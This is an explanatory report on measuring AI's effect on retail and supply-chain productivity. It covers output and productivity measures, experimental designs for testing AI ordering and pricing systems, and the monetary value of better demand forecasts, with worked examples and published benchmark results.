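# AI and productivity in retail and supply chains: the evidence and how it is estimated

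## How a retailer's productivity is counted, and which decisions AI makes

Retailers and their suppliers use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, order stock, set prices, run warehouses, plan deliveries and answer customers. These uses raise productivity if they help a business produce more from the labour, buildings, equipment and stock it has. A factory can count the goods it makes, but a shop's output is harder to measure because other firms made nearly everything it sells.

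### What a shop produces

Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, describes retail output as a bundle of services: sourcing, displaying and selling goods. The goods themselves are someone else's output. Betancourt, in *Distribution services, technological change and the evolution of retailing and distribution*, sorts the services into five: a location that customers can reach, information, range, ambience, and assurance that the product is available at the time and in the form the customer wants. Each costs the retailer money. Keeping a product in stock, for example, takes more storage. Betancourt and Gautschi (1993) point out in *Two Essential Characteristics of Retail Markets and Their Economic Consequences* that more service also reduces customers' own costs, yet shops usually don't charge for it separately. The price of milk, for example, has to cover the cost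 of the shop being open at ten at night.

Because a retailer's service has no separate price, statisticians estimate its value from the accounts. They can use sales adjusted for price changes, gross margin (sales minus the cost of the goods sold), or value added (gross margin minus rent, electricity and everything else the retailer buys in). In *Measuring Retail Employment and Labor Productivity* (2021), a National Academies panel of US experts prefers value added in theory, because it isolates what the retailer's own staff and capital contribute. However, the data for value added are scarce, and gross margin already excludes the largest input, the goods themselves.

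As long as goods, rent and the rest keep the same shares of the sales price, all three measures of output grow at the same rate. When the shares shift, the growth rates can differ widely. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compared two of the measures for several kinds of shop in figures last updated in May 2025. Between 2004 and 2022, output per hour in American grocery stores rose by 27% when measured by price-adjusted sales but fell by 4% when measured by price-adjusted gross margin, for the same shops and hours. In clothing stores, it rose by 133% and 82% respectively. A claim that AI made a grocer more productive therefore means little unless we know which measure of output it uses.

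### One shop's accounts

A hypothetical shop with 40 workers has yearly sales of 10.0 million, in any currency. Its goods cost 7.0 million, which leaves a gross margin of 3.0 million. A better ordering system then keeps popular products on the shelf, and the shop sells 2% more units at the same prices with the same staff.

| | Before | With 2% more units |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10.00m | 10.20m |
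| Cost of goods sold | 7.00m | 7.14m |
| Gross margin | 3.00m | 3.06m |
| Workers | 40 | 40 |
| Gross margin per worker | 75,000 | 76,500 |

Margin per worker rises by 2%, in line with units, if the existing staff have time to shelve and sell the extra goods. If the shop has to hire one more person, margin per worker is about 74,600, slightly less than at the start. If the shop rents the ordering system for 60,000 a year, the fee equals the extra margin. Gross margin per worker still rises by 2%, because gross margin is calculated before software fees, but value added would not rise.

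### Four ratios

Economists use "productivity" for several different ratios. The simplest is

labour productivity = output ÷ workers (or hours worked).

The 75,000 above is labour productivity with gross margin as the output. The ratio leaves out capital, so a shop that replaces cashiers with machines raises it even when the machines cost more than the wages they save. Total factor productivity, or TFP, deals with this by dividing output by labour and capital together:

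TFP = Y ÷ (K^α × L^(1−α)).

Y is output, K capital, L labour, and α the weight of capital. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, apply this formula to a survey of American executives and set α at 0.20 for low-skill services. If the example shop had needed 5% more capital to get its 2% more output, the extra capital would account for one percentage point (0.20 × 5%), and TFP would have risen by only about 1%. TFP is what remains after accounting for the measured inputs, so it also includes the effects of anything unmeasured, such as economies of scale, a better manager or rented software. Baslandze and colleagues found that most AI spending goes on subscriptions, services and training, which firms book as running costs rather than capital.

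The other distinction concerns output in money against output in quantities. Haltiwanger (2016), in *Firm Dynamics and Productivity*, sets out the two versions of TFP. In the simplest case, where doubling the inputs doubles the output, they are

physical productivity = quantity ÷ combined inputs

revenue productivity = price × physical productivity.

Researchers usually want to measure physical productivity but usually have to use revenue productivity, because company databases seldom record a firm's own prices. The usual method is to divide the firm's revenue by a price index for the whole industry. Any difference between the firm's prices and the industry average stays in the result, so a shop can look more productive just because it charges more than its rivals. Physical productivity is hard to measure in retail even with perfect data, because quantities of different goods, such as milk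 and coats, can't be meaningfully added together. In practice, the term in retail means sales or margin after removing the shop's own price changes.

All four ratios miss much of what customers value. If the example shop opens two hours longer each evening and its weekly sales stay the same, hours worked go up and labour productivity goes down, although shoppers who work late are better off. The National Academies panel could not say how any of the standard output measures might reflect the benefit of a wider range of products. Faster delivery counts only if customers pay for it or buy more.

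Work can also move between the shop and its customers. In Betancourt's account, warehouse clubs charge lower prices but sell in bulk and leave the storing to the buyer. Home delivery shifts work from the customer to the retailer, whose employees pick the groceries and drive them over. Mandel (2020), in *Pre-Pandemic Retail and Warehouse Productivity and Hours Growth, and Post-Pandemic Implications*, tried to explain why measured productivity growth in American retail slowed sharply just as shopping moved online. Mandel treated the distribution of goods as the joint product of paid hours in shops, online warehouses and local delivery, and the unpaid hours that households spend shopping. On that view, a service that saves shoppers time can be a real gain even if it adds to the payroll.

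Even the number of paid hours depends on which work is counted as retail. In an experimental series, BLS added between 10% and 100% of the hours worked in transport and warehousing to those of the retail sector. Output stayed the same, so measured labour productivity changed only because the sector's boundary did. An AI system that saves hours in a contractor's warehouse therefore does not change the retailer's own labour productivity, unless the contractor lowers its charges and the retailer counts those charges.

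### The measures managers use

Managers rarely steer by any of these ratios. They use operating measures, which they can read off the stock system every day. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, give the two that the Chinese company Alibaba uses for its online shopping platform Tmall:

stockout rate = days that end with the product sold out ÷ all days

turnover time = average stock at the end of the day ÷ average daily sales.

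Turnover time, measured in days, is roughly how long a unit stays in stock before someone buys it. A third common measure, margin earned on stock, is yearly gross margin divided by the average value of the stock at cost.

Holding more stock lowers the stockout rate but lengthens turnover time. Alibaba trains its ordering system on a weighted combination of the two, in which cutting the stockout rate by one percentage point counts as much as cutting turnover time by about two days. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this combination replaces raw profit as the system's target. Textbook inventory theory would instead put a cost on each unit of unmet demand and each unit left over, but Xie and colleagues explain that those costs are hard to establish, since a customer who finds the product sold out leaves no record of having wanted it.

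A retailer can improve an operating measure without raising its productivity. Suppose the example shop holds stock that cost 700,000. Its turnover time is 36.5 days and it earns 4.3 of margin for every 1 of stock. New software lets it sell the same goods from 10% less stock, so turnover time falls to about 33 days and margin on stock rises to nearly 4.8. Margin per worker is still 75,000. The shop saves the cost of financing 70,000 of stock. For Alibaba, Xie and colleagues report an estimated reduction of 350 million yuan from an average stock of 5 billion, which saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital, or 3.8% of the reduction. At that rate the example shop saves under 2,700 a year, compared with the 60,000 it would earn from selling 2% more.

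Holding less stock can also raise gross margin where goods spoil or go out of fashion, because the shop throws away or marks down fewer of them. The International Growth Centre (2024), a research organisation, surveyed small shops in Lusaka, Zambia, and separated out "inventory choice productivity", in effect a shop's skill in choosing what to stock. Shops with more of this skill had a smaller share of unsold goods. But a retailer can also shorten its turnover time by slashing prices, which lowers the margin, or by dropping every slow-selling product, which takes away range that some customers valued.

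The stockout rate doesn't measure how many sales a shop lost. Alibaba's formula counts a day as a stockout if demand equalled or exceeded the stock, so a day when the last customer bought the last unit counts the same as a day when fifty people found none left. Some of those fifty will have bought another brand in the same shop. Cutting the rate from 5% of days to 3% would raise units sold by about 2% only if the products had been missing all day and nobody had accepted a substitute. The gain is probably much smaller in most shops.

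### Who or what decides

Long before the current AI systems, retailers had software for most of the decisions involved in getting goods from a supplier's lorry to a customer's bag.

| Decision | Older method | AI now in use or on trial |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: how much will sell? | Averages of past sales, seasonal formulas, spreadsheets | Predictive machine learning; some generative AI |
| Order: how much to buy, and when? | Reorder rules; a forecast followed by a standard optimisation | Reinforcement learning; predictive machine learning |
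| Price: what to charge, when to mark down? | Fixed mark-up over cost, scheduled sales | Predictive machine learning; some reinforcement learning |
| Store and move: which shelf, which van, which route? | Fixed layouts, route-planning software | Predictive machine learning; reinforcement learning |
| Sell: what to show and tell the customer? | Keyword search, scripted menus | Predictive machine learning for recommendations; generative AI for chat and text |

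Predictive machine learning uses patterns in past data to estimate an unknown number, such as next week's sales of one shirt in one size. Ordinary statistical forecasting does that too, and there is no clear boundary between the two. Older forecasting software typically takes a few inputs for one product at a time and applies a formula that a person chose. A machine-learning model works out the pattern from many inputs and can apply what it learns about one product to another. At Alibaba, a single model covers more than a million combinations of product and warehouse, and in one of the company's tests it used 190 numbers describing each product's situation.

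A retailer with a demand forecast must still decide what to order. The traditional method, "predict then optimise", estimates demand and then calculates the best order from that estimate. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system to choose the order directly, by trial and error, usually in a simulation of past seasons. The system learns to favour orders that score well over weeks rather than just the next day. Systems trained this way often keep much of the traditional method. For example, the classical "base stock" rule sets a target stock level and orders the difference between that target and the stock already in the warehouse or on the way. If the target is 120 units and the shop has 80, it orders 40. Xie and colleagues kept that subtraction and used a neural network to set the target. *ORPR* (2025) describes another hybrid, in which a model first learns from solutions produced by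 conventional planning mathematics and is then adjusted in a simulator that scores turnover and lost sales.

Generative AI produces text, images or other content, so it is naturally suited to selling, through chatbots and product descriptions, but its use has begun to spread up the supply chain. *Flowr* (2026) describes a system for supermarket chains in which a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, forecasts sales of every product in every branch from till records, loyalty-card data and holiday calendars. The model passes its forecasts to other software agents that monitor stock and place orders.

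A large retailer may run all of these applications at once, so "firms that use AI" is a loose category. In *From the firm- to the application-level*, Castellacci (2026) proposes classifying each application separately, by criteria that include its technology and its aim. An application aimed at efficiency should reduce costs or hours, while one aimed at the market should affect revenue, where price and quantity are hard to separate.

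The older software also matters because most tests compare the AI with it. *Flowr* compares its forecasts with manual spreadsheets, which are easy to beat. Alibaba's new system was compared with either an earlier version of reinforcement learning or predict-then-optimise software, and Xie and colleagues attribute part of its larger gain on domestic products to the cruder software it replaced there. The predict-then-optimise models were also cheap to run. A team of engineers with one or two scientists could maintain them, while Alibaba's earlier reinforcement learning needed a dedicated team of algorithm scientists. Those salaries are part of labour input, but a count that covers only shop or warehouse staff leaves them out.

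## How a company tests an AI system on its own operations

A company that tests its own ordering or pricing system can decide who gets the system and when, whereas economists who compare many firms have to look for an outside cause that pushed certain firms towards AI (an "instrumental variable"). But the company can't know how the same products would have sold in the same week without the new system, so every test design substitutes something else for that missing result. The table lists the usual designs, roughly from strongest to weakest.

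| Design | What stands in for "without the system" | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Customers, products or shops that a draw left on the old system | Treating one does not affect another |
| Switchback | The whole business, in periods when a draw turned the system off | The effects of one period fade before they distort the next |
| Difference-in-differences | The change among products or shops still waiting for the system | Both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount |
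| Simulation | A computer replay of the old system | The replay gets demand and deliveries right |
| Comparison with last year | The same business a year earlier | Nothing else that matters has changed |

### Randomising customers, products or shops

If chance decides who gets the new system, the groups with and without it are alike on average, so a large enough difference between them can be attributed to the system. Online retailers routinely randomise customers to test search results and page layouts. They can't test stocking decisions this way because all customers buy from the same inventory, and they avoid it for prices. Amazon shows all visitors the same price at any given time, as Amazon Science's *The science of price experiments in the Amazon Store* explains. In Europe, competition law also makes it difficult to test different prices on different people, according to *Two-Sided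 Prioritized Ranking* (2025).

Retailers tend to randomise products or whole shops, which gives less precise results than randomising customers. There are far fewer products than customers, and a few bestsellers bring in much of the revenue, so chance can put most of the bestsellers in the same group.

A more serious problem is interference, which occurs when treating one product changes the sales of another in the comparison group. Suppose a customer buys a discounted fleece jacket instead of the full-price one next to it. The treated group gains a sale and the comparison group loses one, but the retailer sells one jacket either way. Roemheld and Rao (2024), in *Interference Produces False-Positive Pricing Experiments*, measured this distortion at the online fashion retailer Zalando by testing the same pricing treatment twice in each of two countries, once randomising individual articles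 and once randomising clusters of similar articles. The estimated commercial effect was 61% by article and 41% by cluster in one country, and 62% and 35% in the other. Even the lower figures may be too high, because in Zalando's browsing data one customer in three still saw both treated and untreated articles when the clusters were coarse.

Interference can also hide a gain. In Amazon's example, a new pricing policy brings more visitors to one kitchen chair's page, and some of them buy an untreated chair from the list of similar items. To reduce this bias, Amazon identifies products whose prices affect each other's demand and assigns all the substitutes in a cluster to the same group. In simulations this removed only 37% of the bias, and a test with fewer, larger units is less precise. Roemheld and Rao conclude that a careful comparison without randomisation may be a reasonable alternative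 to a clustered experiment, so the order in the table is not strict.

Randomising customers doesn't keep the two groups independent when stock is limited, because both draw on the same units. *A fundamental problem of hypothesis testing with finite inventory in e-commerce* (2020) models two ranking algorithms that perform equally well when each runs alone. When they are tested side by side, they show a statistically significant difference almost 20% of the time, compared with the usual 5% tolerance for false positives. *A/B Testing Under Stockouts* finds that standard estimates are too high when the new system moves sales of all products in the same direction, and proposes a correction based on where demand goes when a product runs out.

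### When products compete for warehouse space

With ordering systems, products also interfere with each other by competing for warehouse space. Suppose a warehouse has room for 100 units across two products, and customers would buy everything that arrives. When orders exceed 100 units, the warehouse divides the space in proportion to the orders. The old system orders 60 units of each product, so 50 of each arrive. The new system orders 90 units per product.

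| | Product A: ordered → received | Product B: ordered → received | Total sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the old system | 60 → 50 | 60 → 50 | 100 |
| Only A on the new system | 90 → 60 | 60 → 40 | 100 |
| Both on the new system | 90 → 50 | 90 → 50 | 100 |

If products A and B share space for 100 units and only A uses the new system, A might receive 60 units and B 40. A test that compares the two would find a gain of 50%. But the true gain from using the system for both products is zero, because A's 10 extra units took space from B. Testing more products would not remove this error. With 500 of 1,000 products on the new system and room for an average of 50 units of each, treated products would still receive 60 units and untreated ones 40, and the larger sample would make the wrong estimate look more certain.

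Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyse such tests in general in *Preliminary Bias Analysis of Experiments for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control Policies*. In their model, a seller with limited capacity stocks many products over many periods and loses the sale when a product runs out. They find that whether a test overestimates or underestimates the new system's effect depends on what the system improves.

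If the new system corrects forecasts that were wrong on average, randomising products overstates the gain, as in the two-product warehouse example. A switchback understates it, because stock ordered under the new system is still there after the switch back to the old one and improves the old system's results. In this case, a retailer that runs both tests can expect the true gain to lie between the two estimates.

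If the new forecasts are the same on average but less scattered, randomising products gives roughly the right estimate of the gain, while the switchback overstates it. Randomising products probably works here because the treated products don't take more space overall. Chen and colleagues also examine a "pairwise" design, which randomises over products and periods together, but it reduces the bias only in some cases. The retailer therefore needs some idea of what its new system does better before it can choose a test.

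### Turning the system on and off

In a switchback experiment, a company chooses at random, for each period, whether to run the whole business on the new system or the old one. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a retailer testing software that plans promotions. Promoting some products takes sales from others, so the retailer treats its entire range as a single experimental unit. This leaves no comparison group of products that could lose sales or space to the treated ones. In the two-product warehouse, a switchback would correctly measure sales of 100 units in both settings.

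The remaining danger is carryover from one period to the next. Suppose the old system orders 100 units a week and the new one 110, customers buy everything, and deliveries take a week. If the retailer alternates the systems weekly, it sells the old system's 100 units in the new system's weeks and the new system's 110 units in the old system's weeks, so the better system looks worse. If the retailer instead flips a coin each week to choose the system, the measured difference is zero on average, and the test misses the 10 extra units a week that the retailer would sell with the new system.

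Bojinov and colleagues deal with this by specifying how many periods, m, an earlier setting can still affect the outcome. They then count only results from periods in which the setting has been the same for m + 1 periods in a row:

effect = average outcome after m + 1 periods on − average outcome after m + 1 periods off.

Where deliveries are slow, a retailer can't test an AI system by switching it on and off frequently, because the effects of one setting carry over into the next. With a daily coin toss and a two-week delivery time, the chance that any given day ends a run of 15 "on" days is 1 in 32,768. The retailer has to switch in long blocks, but a year contains only 26 two-week blocks. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (Xiong, Chin and Taylor, 2024) shows that less frequent switching reduces the bias from carryover but makes the estimate noisier. It also reports that, for a ride-hailing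 platform, blocks of random length, on average twice as long as the company's usual ones, cut the mean squared error by a third.

For prices, which take effect faster than orders, Amazon uses a compromise. It applies the new policy to some products for about three weeks, then swaps the groups, and discards the first week's data after each change. This can lower the standard error, a measure of an estimate's imprecision, by 40% to 50%. Redrawing the groups every day lowers it by 60% but gives no protection against carryover. *Regular Balanced Switchback Designs for Robust Multi-Unit Online Experimentation*, by Masoero, Missault and colleagues, reports a reduction of 40% to 60% in simulations when every product also spends equal time on the new system. However, all the results in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025) require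 that treating one product not affect others, so these designs would fail in the two-product warehouse.

Choosing m too small can give the estimate the wrong sign. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) simulates a system with a true effect of +20. With strong carryover, the estimate is about −20, and statistical adjustment for other influences doesn't correct it. A company can test how long carryover lasts with the methods in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026), but they only establish a minimum duration. For ordering systems, a sensible starting point for m is the delivery time plus the time it takes to sell what arrived.

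### Staged rollouts

Many companies launch a system in stages anyway, which gives them a comparison group for a while. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before).

The first subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups, and the second removes whatever happened to both, such as a hot summer.

In September 2025, managers at the Chinese online retailer JD.com chose 331 snack products for a trial of a new AI ordering system. *ORPR* first compares these with similar products that stayed on the old system, and finds that the treated products' in-stock rate was 2.29% higher. It then accounts for the difference between the two groups in September 2024, when both were on the old system, and the gain shrinks to 0.47%. Most of the apparent improvement was probably a difference between the two sets of products that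 existed before the trial.

The estimate is still wrong if the groups would have changed differently without the system. A retailer can check whether they followed the same trend in the months before launch, but they might have diverged afterward anyway. Amazon uses each product's history to predict its outcome without treatment, then subtracts that prediction, rather than the product's earlier level, from the actual outcome. It then compares treated products only with similar untreated ones. The best remedy is to randomize the rollout order, so that the early and late groups differ only by chance. Even then, products treated early can distort the comparison by taking warehouse space from those still waiting.

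### Replaying the old system, or looking back a year

After a full rollout, no comparison group remains. Xie and colleagues report that once Alibaba had moved all its imported products to its new ordering system, it simulated what the old system would have ordered, using actual delivery times. The simulation compares both systems on the same products in the same weeks, which avoids chance differences between groups and carryover from one system to the other. But a mistake in the simulator biases the estimate.

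One large online retailer has checked its simulator against live tests. Its older simulator assumed that each order arrives complete after some delay. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) describes a newer one in which orders can arrive in several shipments or fall short. In a replay of past data on the newer simulator, an ordering system trained on the older version scored 9.6% better than a simple textbook rule, and one trained on the newer version scored 17.8% better. In live randomised trials using a similar score, the system trained on the older version had no detectable gain, and the one trained on the newer version gained 3.5% and 2.7%. The replay and live figures aren't directly comparable, because the live trials compared the systems with the retailer's existing production system, which was presumably harder to beat than the textbook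 rule. The newer simulator did predict the change in stock levels in the first live trial to within the margin of error.

Comparing results with last year's requires no simulator or comparison group, but the evidence is weak as a result. At JD.com, the cost of holding stock rose by 3.7% over the year for products on the new system and by 22% for products not on it. The system therefore probably kept the cost down, although a comparison with last year alone would suggest that it raised it. Before-and-after tests are still popular. The online printing company Vista ran more than 200 of them on prices in a year, using machine learning to predict what sales would otherwise have been, according to *Time split testing for pricing optimization at scale* (2022). Vista turned to switchbacks because before-and-after tests rely on strong assumptions and often can't detect small effects.

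### Sales that nobody records

Sales equal demand or stock, whichever is smaller. If 70 customers each want one unit of a product and the shop has 50, the till records 50 sales. Measured against those sales, a correct forecast of 70 looks 40% too high, and a forecast of 50 looks perfect. A system that learns from those sales will order 50 again.

Unseen demand distorts replays in particular, which Chen and colleagues give as a reason for preferring live experiments. The direction of the error depends on which system was running when the company collected the data. Suppose the new system stocked 50 units and sold out, while the old one would have stocked 80 and might have sold 70. A replay based on recorded sales shows the old system selling only 50 units and leaving 30 unsold, which exaggerates the gain from the new system. If the company instead tests a new system that stocks more on data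 from the old system with many stockouts, the replay misses the extra sales and understates the gain.

Alibaba estimates unmet demand from the time of day when a product ran out. If customers arrive evenly and a shop open for twelve hours sells its 50 units in the first six, it could have sold about 100. The shop's total loss also depends on how many customers accept a substitute, which varies by product. *Bayesian Inference of Arrival Rate and Substitution Behavior from Sales Transaction Data* (2015) estimates that over 151 time periods a bakery lost sales of 1,535 chocolate chip cookies, 791 oatmeal and 707 double chocolate. Its customers were mostly unwilling to take a different cookie. *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution* (2026) develops a method for shops whose records don't show who bought a substitute, and tests it at simulated stockout rates of 25% and 50%.

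A live experiment with a comparison group measures actual sales directly, but it can't count the customers who left without buying because a product was out of stock. For this reason, JD.com excluded stockout losses from its live results. A retailer that wants to measure these losses can deliberately overstock a random sample of products for a few weeks and see how many units customers buy.

### Pilots, short tests and published results

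Companies tend to try a new system where they expect it to help most. An estimate from such a trial may be correct for the products tested but too high for the rest. Alibaba's first pilot covered imported products that the company chose because their stock was in poor shape, and it cut turnover time by 9.5 days. The later estimate for all imported products was a cut of one day.

Products chosen for a bad record also tend to improve without help. Suppose a product normally takes 50 days to sell but took 60 last season because of bad weather. Its turnover time will probably fall by 10 days whatever software the company uses. If the company uses difference-in-differences to compare it with ordinary products, the estimated effect of the software will include those 10 days. To avoid this, the company can choose the pilot products at random, or compare them with products that have equally bad records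 and stay on the old system.

A test can also end too early. When a new system orders less, surplus stock from the old one keeps shelves full at first, so the first weeks show few stockouts and understate how far stock will eventually fall. JD.com's trial lasted 30 days, and preparing stock typically takes 12 to 14 days, so for much of the first half customers were buying goods that the old system had ordered. Software that saves warehouse staff time doesn't raise output per paid hour until managers change the rota or give people other work. Xiong and colleagues estimated how the effects of past experiments at the ride-hailing platform changed with the length of treatment, and 68% of them switched between positive and negative. For instance, a higher fare first puts off passengers and later attracts drivers, which shortens waits.

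A company can correct for this by running the test until stock and staffing have settled, but that can be slow and expensive. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) describes a shortcut for a delivery platform considering adding couriers. A short switchback test measures how much extra couriers reduce delays, and a separate model estimates how much customers' long-term spending responds to delays. Multiplying the two gives the long-run effect on spending, as long as the extra couriers affect customers mainly through delays.

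Outsiders mostly learn about the tests that companies choose to publish. Suppose many retailers test a system whose true gain is 1%, with a standard error of one percentage point, and publish only results that are positive and statistically significant. About one test in six would qualify, and the average published gain would be 2.5%. Larger tests reduce this exaggeration, and companies can remove it by committing, before they see the results, to publish them. Retailers rarely do this. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the published accounts of ordering systems at Alibaba, Amazon and JD.com omit many details for confidentiality. A repeat trial is the next best check, particularly if the company also reports its failures, as the online retailer with the two simulators did with its first live trial.

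## Demand forecasting: what a smaller error is worth

Demand forecasts are easier to test than most of the AI a retailer uses. A company can hold back the last few weeks of its sales records, have a model predict them from the rest, and measure the error. This test needs no comparison group, although sales records don't show demand for products that were out of stock. The financial value of a smaller error is harder to estimate, because a forecast makes no money until someone uses it to order stock.

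### What goes in and what comes out

A retail forecast combines the past sales of each product in each shop with what the retailer already knows about the coming weeks, including planned prices and promotions, holidays, paydays and sometimes a weather forecast. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, used public sales records from four retailers to measure how much this advance information matters. One of their models, the widely used LightGBM, adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Without the advance information, its error rose by about a third on soft drinks at Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain with frequent deals, but by less than 1% at Walmart. Prices and promotions accounted for most of the difference where a retailer recorded them, while events and paydays mattered little.

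The output is a range of likely demand, usually a list of quantiles. The 90% quantile is the number of units that demand should not exceed on nine days out of ten. Iyer and Dabbeeru's 80% ranges contained 79% of actual sales figures for one product in one shop, but only about two-thirds for a whole shop. A manager who plans staffing from the shop-level range will therefore see sales fall outside it more often than expected. For slow sellers, the ranges were a poor guide to whether anything would sell at all. On most of the data, a product's share of days without a sale over the past year was a better guide.

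### How error is scored

A common score for forecast error adds up all the errors, ignoring their direction, and divides by total sales. The result depends on how the retailer groups sales before calculating it. Suppose a shop forecasts sales of 10 units for each of two yoghurts and sells 14 of one and 6 of the other. The error is 40% by product and zero for yoghurt as a whole. Another common score, the mean absolute percentage error, divides each error by that day's sales, which is impossible when nothing sold.

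The M5 competition of 2020, in which contestants forecast 28 days of Walmart's sales, used a score that avoids the division by zero:

scaled error = √(average squared forecast error ÷ average squared change in past sales from one day to the next).

A scaled error of 0.5 means that the typical forecast error is half the size of the typical daily change. The competition weighted these scaled errors by each product's sales in dollars and averaged them over 12 levels, from one product in one shop to the whole chain.

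Neither kind of score looks at the range. For that, forecasters use the quantile loss, which *Chronos-2* (2025), the first report on Amazon's pretrained forecasting model, also uses to train the model. For the quantile q,

loss = q × units by which the forecast was too low + (1 − q) × units by which it was too high.

### One order for a fresh product

The one-period ordering problem is the textbook way to put a price on forecast error. A shopkeeper orders once, before knowing demand, and throws away whatever is left at the end of the day. Cu is the cost of having one unit too few, and Co is the cost of having one too many. If a fresh product sells for 10, costs 6 and has no resale value, Cu is 4, the lost margin, and Co is 6.

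Each extra unit is worth ordering as long as its expected gain exceeds its expected loss. If F(Q) is the probability that demand is no higher than the order Q, the last unit breaks even when

Cu × (1 − F(Q)) = Co × F(Q), which gives F(Q) = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co).

Here the ratio is 4 ÷ 10, so the best order is the 40% quantile of demand. This is below average demand, because a discarded unit costs more than a missed sale. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 30, the order is 92.4 units. Expected profit, before wages and other running costs, is

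Cu × mean − (Cu + Co) × standard deviation × 0.386 = 400 − 116 = 284,

where 0.386 is the height of the standard normal curve at its 40% quantile. The shop would earn 400 if it knew demand exactly, so uncertainty costs it 116. That cost is proportional to the standard deviation, and a forecast with a 20% smaller error removes 20% of it.

| | Standard deviation 30 | Standard deviation 24 |
|---|---|---|
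| Best order | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| Expected sales | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Expected leftovers | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Expected missed sales | 16.2 | 12.9 |
| Expected profit | 284 | 307 |

Profit rises by 8%. Profit here equals gross margin, because the cost of goods includes the units thrown away. If the same staff can handle the extra sales, margin per worker on this product therefore rises by 8% too. The shop also discards a fifth less.

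The ordering problem also shows that the score to use is the quantile loss, set at the retailer's own cost ratio. At q = 0.4, the loss is 0.4 for each unit short and 0.6 for each unit over. Multiplying by 10 gives the shop's costs of 4 and 6, so a retailer can express the difference between competing models in money, which the M5 score doesn't allow.

Cu is the weak point of the calculation because few retailers know what a missed sale costs them. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022), which describes an Amazon system that directly learns how much to order, cites survey estimates that only 15% to 23% of customers will wait for an out-of-stock product. If half the customers who find the fresh product sold out buy something else in the shop at the same margin, Cu falls to 2 and the better forecast is worth 15 instead of 23.

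The example also assumes that the forecast is right on average. When Iyer and Dabbeeru kept a fifth of the products out of training, LightGBM's forecasts for them came to between 66% and 93% of actual sales, depending on the data set. A shopkeeper who ordered the fresh product from a forecast of two-thirds of true demand would expect a profit of about 224, a drop of 60, which is more than twice the gain from the smaller standard deviation. Most of LightGBM's shortfall arose because the model used each product's identity as an input and had not been trained on these products. Without that input, its forecasts for them came to between 85% and 105% of sales, but its forecasts for the products it had been trained on became less accurate.

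### Goods that keep

A tin of soup left over today can be sold tomorrow, so Co is only the cost of keeping it for a day. Suppose that cost is 0.10. This is a high estimate, because at the 3.8% a year that Alibaba pays for capital, financing a tin that cost 6 costs less than 0.001 a day. With the same price and demand as before, and a delivery every morning, the ratio is 4 ÷ 4.1, or about 98%.

The shop therefore stocks up to 159 tins and misses about 0.3 sales a day. Uncertainty costs it 7.0 a day, nearly all of it for storage. With the better forecast, the shop can lower its stock level to 147 tins, and the cost falls to 5.6. The same 20% cut in error saves 1.4 a day on the soup, compared with 23 on the fresh product. The saving is smaller because the shop was already using extra stock to protect itself against bad forecasts, and extra stock costs little when nothing spoils.

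Accurate forecasts are worth more when deliveries are slow, because stock has to cover forecast errors over the whole wait. Fashion is closer to fresh food because surplus stock loses value. If the shop can't reorder during the season, each surplus coat costs it the markdown needed to clear it.

### Tests on retail sales

Most of the leading M5 entries used LightGBM. The winner averaged several such models with hand-designed inputs and scored 0.520. *AME-TS* (2026) reports 0.506 for a newer kind of model after further training on the Walmart data, an improvement of under 3%.

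The newer kind is the pretrained model, which learns from large collections of data from many fields and can then forecast a new series without being fitted to it. On *fev-bench* (2025), a set of 100 forecasting tasks from energy, retail, health and other fields, pretrained models were on average substantially more accurate than the best statistical methods and the best models trained for each task. The baseline is the "seasonal naive" forecast, which repeats the sales of one season earlier, such as the same week last year. On average, Amazon's Chronos-2 had a quantile loss 47% lower than the baseline, compared with 20% lower for a combination of classical statistical methods. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the model, reports that its average improvement over the baseline was 11.8 percentage points larger than that of the best tree-based method, using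 a score for single-number forecasts. It also reports that the model forecasts 100 series in under a second on a mid-range chip.

Retail is a harder test for pretrained models, because a large retailer has thousands of related series to train its own model on and knows its promotions in advance. Iyer and Dabbeeru compared Google's pretrained TimesFM with LightGBM and with a neural network of their own, both tuned to each data set. The table shows results for five of their nine data sets, as M5-style scores averaged over all levels (lower is better).

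| | Seasonal naive | TimesFM, past sales only | TimesFM with the plan | Tuned LightGBM | Average of LightGBM and neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 1.146 | 0.964 | 0.982 | 0.697 | 0.658 |
| Favorita (Ecuador) | 0.662 | 0.518 | 0.501 | 0.448 | 0.403 |
| Breakfast foods, 77 shops | 1.038 | 0.691 | 0.482 | 0.494 | 0.469 |
| Dominick's, soft drinks | 1.001 | 0.909 | 0.770 | 0.680 | 0.650 |
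| Dominick's, cheese | 1.187 | 0.727 | 0.612 | 0.532 | 0.477 |

With past sales alone, TimesFM's error was 9% to 41% below the simple rule's across the nine data sets. Adding the plan of prices and promotions usually made it more accurate, but it beat tuned LightGBM only on the breakfast foods. A retailer without data scientists could get a fair part of the gain this way at little cost, but it would still have to check the results. When Timestral, a pretrained model that the French company Mistral released in October 2026, was given the plan, its error on painkillers was ten times the simple rule's because it forecast far too many sales.

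Iyer and Dabbeeru did not test Chronos-2, which might have done better than TimesFM. *Chronos-2* reports that the model made good use of promotions on *fev-bench*'s retail tasks. But *When, Not How Much* (2026) tested it on sparse events in Favorita's records, where a plain logistic regression beat all 12 pretrained models. Good scores on Walmart's M5 data also call for some caution. *AME-TS* warns that many pretrained models were trained on that data, which may have included the test answers.

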